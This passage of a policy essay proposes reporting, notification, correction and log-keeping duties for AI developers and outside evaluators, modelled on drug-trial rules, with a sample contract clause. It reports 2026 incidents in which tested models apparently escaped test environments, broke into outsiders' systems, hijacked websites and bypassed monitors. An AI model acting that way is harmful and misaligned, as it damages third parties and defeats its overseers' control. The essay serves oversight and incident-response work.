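| 7. Correct results | The evaluator flags results from a faulty environment. Anyone who published a claim based on them corrects it. | 7 days to flag, 30 days to correct |
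| 8. Keep logs and protect people | Both parties keep transcripts and network logs. Neither punishes a person or company for reporting. | Two years for logs |

Developers and evaluators could adopt most of these duties by contract. Only a legislature can change when a legal deadline starts or force an unwilling developer to report.

### Dividing the duties before the first run

A list of duties would name the person who has to check the internet connection. The companies' accounts of the 2026 breaches did not name that person, and the setup documents that Irregular has promised its customers may not either, because they could record that the machines are offline without naming anyone who has to check.

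Under American, European and international drug rules, the sponsor keeps any duty left off the list of those transferred to the contractor. In AI testing, the developer would take the sponsor's role. For duties on the list, the European rule is the better one to copy, because the developer would still have to make sure the evaluator did the work. The parties should not be able to transfer "all obligations" in one sentence, as American sponsors can, because then neither side has to think about the individual duties.

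Developers have more bargaining power than most evaluators, so a developer might assign every duty on the list to the evaluator. The list would not prevent this, but the developer would gain little because it would still be responsible for any duty that nobody performed. An evaluator could also refuse duties it has no means of performing. For example, an evaluator that can only send prompts to a model cannot investigate why the model misbehaved.

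### Telling each other within a day

The 24-hour notice copies the European rule for investigators, because an evaluator, like a doctor with one patient, sees only part of the evidence.

People who must judge a warning before reporting it may also judge it wrongly. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An evaluator with two or three days to finish thousands of runs would have at least as much reason to dismiss a warning.

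The first notice can be short. It needs to identify the run, the model version, the time and the outside system, and state whether the run has stopped.

Some tests deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a developer doesn't want a notice each time one succeeds. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was given a task it could not complete without escaping its test environment, and tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce 150 notices about behaviour the test was designed to measure. The written scope can prevent these notices by permitting attempts to escape an inner environment but not any contact with the internet. If the scope were vague, evaluators would report inconsistently, with some reporting everything and others nothing.

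### One clock for both parties

The rule that a developer's deadline starts when its evaluator learns of a problem comes from the European guideline on medicines already on sale, which counts a contractor's knowledge as the company's own. Under a 72-hour limit, a developer whose evaluator took the full 24 hours to notify it would still have two days to prepare its first report.

The parties also have to agree on what counts as awareness. A sensible definition is that someone working for either party has seen evidence of the event. A monitor's alert to a person should count as seen after 24 hours, even if nobody has opened it. Otherwise an evaluator could postpone the deadline by ignoring its alerts.

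Under the shared clock, a developer could miss a deadline because its evaluator concealed an event. The law could then fine the evaluator and excuse a developer that had tested the reporting line beforehand and reported promptly once it learned of the event.

### Reporting to the authority

In the Ketek study, neither the sponsor nor its contractor told the FDA about the suspected fraud. The fourth duty therefore requires the developer to report and allows the evaluator to do so if the developer doesn't. The 72-hour deadline matches the one in New York's new law. As with urgent drug reports, the first version can be incomplete. If the parties disagree about what happened, the report should include both accounts.

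The reporting duty needs a lower threshold than California's SB 53, which did not cover the 2026 break-ins. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" would improve the law by including near misses. But the definition might exclude a model that only deleted a third party's records, because deletion doesn't reveal anything confidential. A duty to report any attack on a third party's system would cover deletion and be easier to apply.

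Because an evaluator may hesitate to use its right to report, the developer should have to send the evaluator a copy of its own report, or a written reason for not reporting, before the 72 hours end. This would make it riskier for the developer not to report. If neither document arrived, the evaluator would know that the developer had missed the deadline. Even if the evaluator stayed silent, an inspector could later ask for its 24-hour notices and compare them with the developer's reports.

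Some countries have no authority that collects AI incidents. The contract could then name the national cybersecurity agency.

### Warning the people a test has harmed

The owners of systems that a model has entered, like the volunteers in the Rennes trial, can't protect themselves until somebody tells them what has happened. In the meantime, the owners may keep using a stolen password.

For a shared environment like Irregular's, the contract should normally make the vendor responsible for sending the warning, so that an owner attacked by several developers' models gets one complete account. A developer that runs the environment itself should send its own warnings.

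Reaching the owner can take time. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third affected organisation three days after its first attempt. When an owner doesn't answer, the sender should contact the company that hosts the system or the national cybersecurity agency. A software registry can sometimes trace users whom the developer cannot identify. Anthropic gave the staff of PyPI, the Python software registry, technical details of its model's malicious package.

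Such an early warning will sometimes be wrong, and a small company might take its website offline unnecessarily. The sender can limit this harm by separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects. Changing a password after a false alarm does an owner much less harm than leaving a stolen one in use for a week.

### Warning a vendor's other clients

The vendor would have a duty to warn its clients directly, describing only its own fault and the dates. This is meant to prevent delays like the one Cetero's clients faced.

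Irregular passed on warnings in July 2026, but a client that read Irregular's refusal to answer Martin in August could not tell whether its own tests were safe. If vendors had to notify affected clients within 24 hours, a client that heard nothing would at least know that its vendor considered it unaffected.

Clients pay for confidentiality and may prefer a vendor that promises complete silence. But each client would give up very little confidentiality under this duty, and would be warned when another client's test exposed a fault. The harder problem is that one client can block the arrangement with a contract that forbids the vendor to mention defects found in its tests. To prevent this, the large developers would all have to accept the same exception to confidentiality, or a legislature would have to create it.

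### Correcting results

In the GVK case, European regulators suspended medicines without first proving each study wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes that each finding in an audit of an AI company state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. If a hacking test assumed that the machines were offline and this proved false, the evaluator would flag the results within seven days, the limit for reporting serious breaches in European trials.

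A model could have gained an advantage even in runs that harmed nobody, for example by looking up a technique online. Corrections could therefore change a score noticeably even if, as Irregular might argue, the incidents themselves were too rare to do so.

Suppose a model solves 300 of 1,000 tasks, a score of 30%. According to logs checked later, it went online in 50 runs and solved the task in 40 of them. Without those runs, it solved 260 of 950, or about 27%. The difference could matter if the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 30%. Irregular usually also tests an older or otherwise comparable model as a baseline, so the same fault could distort both scores and the comparison between them.

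The correction should give the result with and without the affected runs, and anyone who has published the original figure should add the correction in the same place. Thirty days is realistic because an evaluator can often repeat a test within days, whereas a drug company may need months to repeat a study.

### Keeping logs and protecting people who report

The developer and the evaluator should each keep a copy of the test records for two years, so that either can find a fault the other has missed. Anthropic took up to eight months to find its January incident, so six months would be too short, while two years leaves a reasonable margin. AI testers don't need to match the 25 years for which European drug sponsors keep records.

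Each extra copy of the logs also increases the risk of theft, and the logs can contain working attack methods and victims' passwords. METR's accidental exposure of a database in May shows that even careful evaluators make mistakes. The parties should encrypt the logs and remove passwords once the owners have changed them. An evaluator without secure storage could leave the full logs with the developer and keep a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

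A contract can protect people in Brook Jackson's position from punishment by either company. The Carnegie Endowment describes SB 53's protections as being for whistleblowers inside AI labs, so the law does little for an evaluator's staff.

The evaluator needs protection as a company too. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that developers promise not to retaliate against researchers who find problems, and that legal protection cover the loss of access to models. A developer that drops an evaluator within a year of a report could also be required to give written reasons. This would deter only the most obvious retaliation, because the developer could still say that another vendor was cheaper, and nobody can force it to renew a contract forever.

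### The summer of 2026 under these duties

The table applies the eight duties to the events of 2026 and assumes that everyone uses the full time allowed.

| Delay | What happened | With the eight duties |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's earliest April incident to its discovery | 12 to 16 weeks | 12 to 16 weeks |
| From Anthropic's January incident to its discovery | 6 to 8 months | 6 to 8 months |
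| From Anthropic identifying three incidents to its first warnings to Irregular and the victims | 3 days | 1 day |
| From Anthropic identifying the incidents to Irregular telling OpenAI | 5 days | 2 days |
| From AISI's alert to its message to OpenAI | 6 days | 1 day |
| From Google learning of its incidents to public disclosure | About 7 weeks | Possibly still 7 weeks |

Anthropic's three days ran from a Friday to a Monday. The proposed deadlines would count weekends, as drug deadlines do, so someone would have had to send the warnings on Saturday.

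Google could still have stayed publicly silent for just as long, because the duties require notification, and public disclosure only when someone has to correct a published claim. But an authority would have known about the incidents by early August and could have published them itself.

The duties would barely have shortened the longest delays. The organisations affected by the earliest April incident could not have heard from Anthropic until 88 to 117 days after it, and faster notice would have saved only two of those days, because nobody had read the relevant logs. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished.

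A reporting duty therefore needs a deadline for checking each test run. If Anthropic or Irregular had reviewed every transcript within seven days of each run and recognised the attack, they could have warned the owners 11 to 16 weeks earlier. That is a large assumption, because Anthropic's first search in July missed an entire set of transcripts. Checking the network logs for outside connections is simpler and doesn't require understanding the model's reasoning. An evaluator could check them before handing over any results.

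### A model contract clause

The following clause is for a paid evaluator that runs tests on its own machines. It includes the extra duty to look at the logs.

> 1. Schedule A names the party that performs each safety and reporting duty. The Developer performs any duty that Schedule A omits, and confirms that the Evaluator has performed the duties assigned to it.
> 2. A party that learns of an action outside the agreed scope must tell the other within 24 hours. It must identify the run, model version, time and outside system, and state whether the run has stopped. It must not wait to establish the cause.
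> 3. A party learns of an action when any of its staff or contractors sees evidence of it, or 24 hours after a monitor alerts them.
> 4. Within 72 hours of either party learning of an attack on an outsider's system, the Developer must report it to [authority] and send the Evaluator a copy or written reasons for not reporting. If the Evaluator receives neither, it may report the attack itself.
> 5. The party named in Schedule A must warn the owner of each affected system at once, and no later than 24 hours after identifying the owner.
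> 6. Within 24 hours of finding a defect that other clients' tests may share, the Evaluator must warn those clients without identifying the Developer or its model.
> 7. The Evaluator must check network logs for outside connections before delivering results, and review all transcripts within seven days of each run. It must flag results affected by a fault within seven days of finding the fault. Each party must correct its published claims within 30 days.
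> 8. Both parties must keep transcripts and network logs for two years.
> 9. Confidentiality terms do not restrict these notices. Giving a notice is not an admission of fault. Neither party may penalise a person or company for giving one in good faith.

The owner of a hacked website normally can't enforce a contract between two other companies. If national law permits, the companies could add a clause letting affected outsiders enforce the duty to warn them.

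### Unpaid and government evaluators

METR takes no money from developers but signs access agreements with them, and the clause could go into one of those. The developer should then pay for log storage and send the warnings to outsiders, because otherwise METR's donors would bear the cost of the developer's safety work. The 24-hour notice should stay, since a five-line message takes an unpaid evaluator almost no time. The agreement should also state that a notice gives the developer no right to delay or edit the evaluator's own report.

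When evaluators work inside a developer's offices, as METR's did at OpenAI, the developer controls the systems, so it should perform nearly all the duties itself. The evaluators should promptly tell the developer about anything they notice.

A government evaluator that designs and runs its own test would take the developer's place on the list. It would keep any duty nobody else had accepted, warn outsiders, and report within 72 hours to a public body outside its own department. It would also have to tell each developer whose model was involved within 24 hours. The shared clock would not apply, because the developer has no contractor to supervise. Any deadline for the developer would start when it was told.

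When an incident involves two developers' models, as AISI's did, access agreements should let the evaluator tell each developer about the other's model, but only what that developer needs to know. A state evaluator's wish to keep its methods secret doesn't justify withholding a warning, because a website's owner can change a password without knowing how the test worked.

### What other proposals already contain

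Several earlier proposals partly cover these duties. Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025 that a coordination centre pass reports of flaws in AI systems to everyone affected. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author works at the research organisation AVERI, proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims under standard contract terms. It treats a serious incident as a reason for auditors to reassess, but none of its eight recommendations requires an evaluator to report an incident in its own test environment.

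The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can compare reports while keeping their own laws. An authority could use those criteria for the 15-day report, but 29 would be far too many for a notice due in 24 hours.

*Trust but Verify*, the study of SB 53 by writers from GovAI, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere, focuses on what the state should do. It calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It builds on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which argued that policymakers should trust developers' expertise but check their claims.

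| Duty | What others have proposed | What the drug comparison adds |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the duties | *Frontier AI Auditing*: standard contract terms | The developer keeps whatever the contract omits |
| Tell the other party | Anthropic: a monitor alerts a human and ends the run | A notice to the developer within 24 hours, before anyone settles the cause |
| Share one clock | No close equivalent | The evaluator's knowledge starts the developer's deadline |
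| Report to the authority | OpenAI and LawAI: wider reporting by developers | The evaluator may report if the developer doesn't |
| Warn outsiders | Longpre and Appel: a centre alerts those affected by a flaw | A named sender and a deadline |
| Warn other clients | Longpre and Appel: shared warnings about flaws in AI systems | Warnings about test environments, despite confidentiality terms |
| Correct results | *Frontier AI Auditing*: findings lapse when assumptions fail | Deadlines, and corrections to the developer's own claims |
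| Keep logs and protect people | *Frontier AI Auditing*: protection for auditors and whistleblowers | Two copies of the logs for two years |

The shared reporting deadline and the evaluator's right to step in therefore draw most heavily on drug law and its failures. The duties to warn other clients and correct results mostly extend ideas that AI researchers already had.

### Cost, liability and the number of reports

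A 24-hour deadline requires someone to be available at weekends, which is hard for an evaluator with five employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates very roughly that its most basic kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. If on-call staff and log storage added $30,000, the price would rise by 5% to 10%. The developer should pay this extra cost, since it chose to have the test. Evaluators whose tests cannot affect outsiders could skip most of the duties. For example, an expert who only asks a model questions and scores the answers would need to correct mistakes and keep records, but would have no break-ins to report.

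A small evaluator may worry more about being sued. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditors have much less money than developers and might reasonably refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. It supports legal protection for those who follow good practice, but warns against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

That suggests protecting the report without excusing the break-in. A developer could not sue an evaluator for breach of confidentiality for sending a required warning, and a court could not treat the warning itself as an admission of fault. The owner of a damaged website could still claim compensation from whoever caused the damage. A contract can prevent the developer's claims but not a criminal prosecution, so evaluators would need legislation to protect them from prosecution.

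The number of reports could overwhelm an authority. In September 2026 Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, which ranged from models bypassing safeguards and setting up message boards to models hijacking websites. They included failed attempts and behaviour the companies had deliberately provoked, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. If 30,000 incidents were reported and an official spent 15 minutes on each, reading the reports would take 7,500 hours, or about four years of one person's work. The FDA's cancer office had a similar problem with the rapid reports it received.

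The fourth duty requires a separate report only for attacks on outsiders' systems, so most of these incidents would not need one. A hijacked website would have to be reported within 72 hours. If a model bypassed a monitor but stayed on its developer's machines, the incident would be counted in a quarterly total. Escape attempts that testers had invited would only be logged. Anthropic's wider search of its transcripts found only four serious break-ins, so urgent reports might be few, although OpenAI's September disclosures suggest that other developers could have more.

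A developer that reports only totals can hide a serious incident among minor ones. To check for this, the authority could read the transcripts of a small random sample of the counted incidents each quarter, much as the FDA's reviewers did with drug sponsors' reports.
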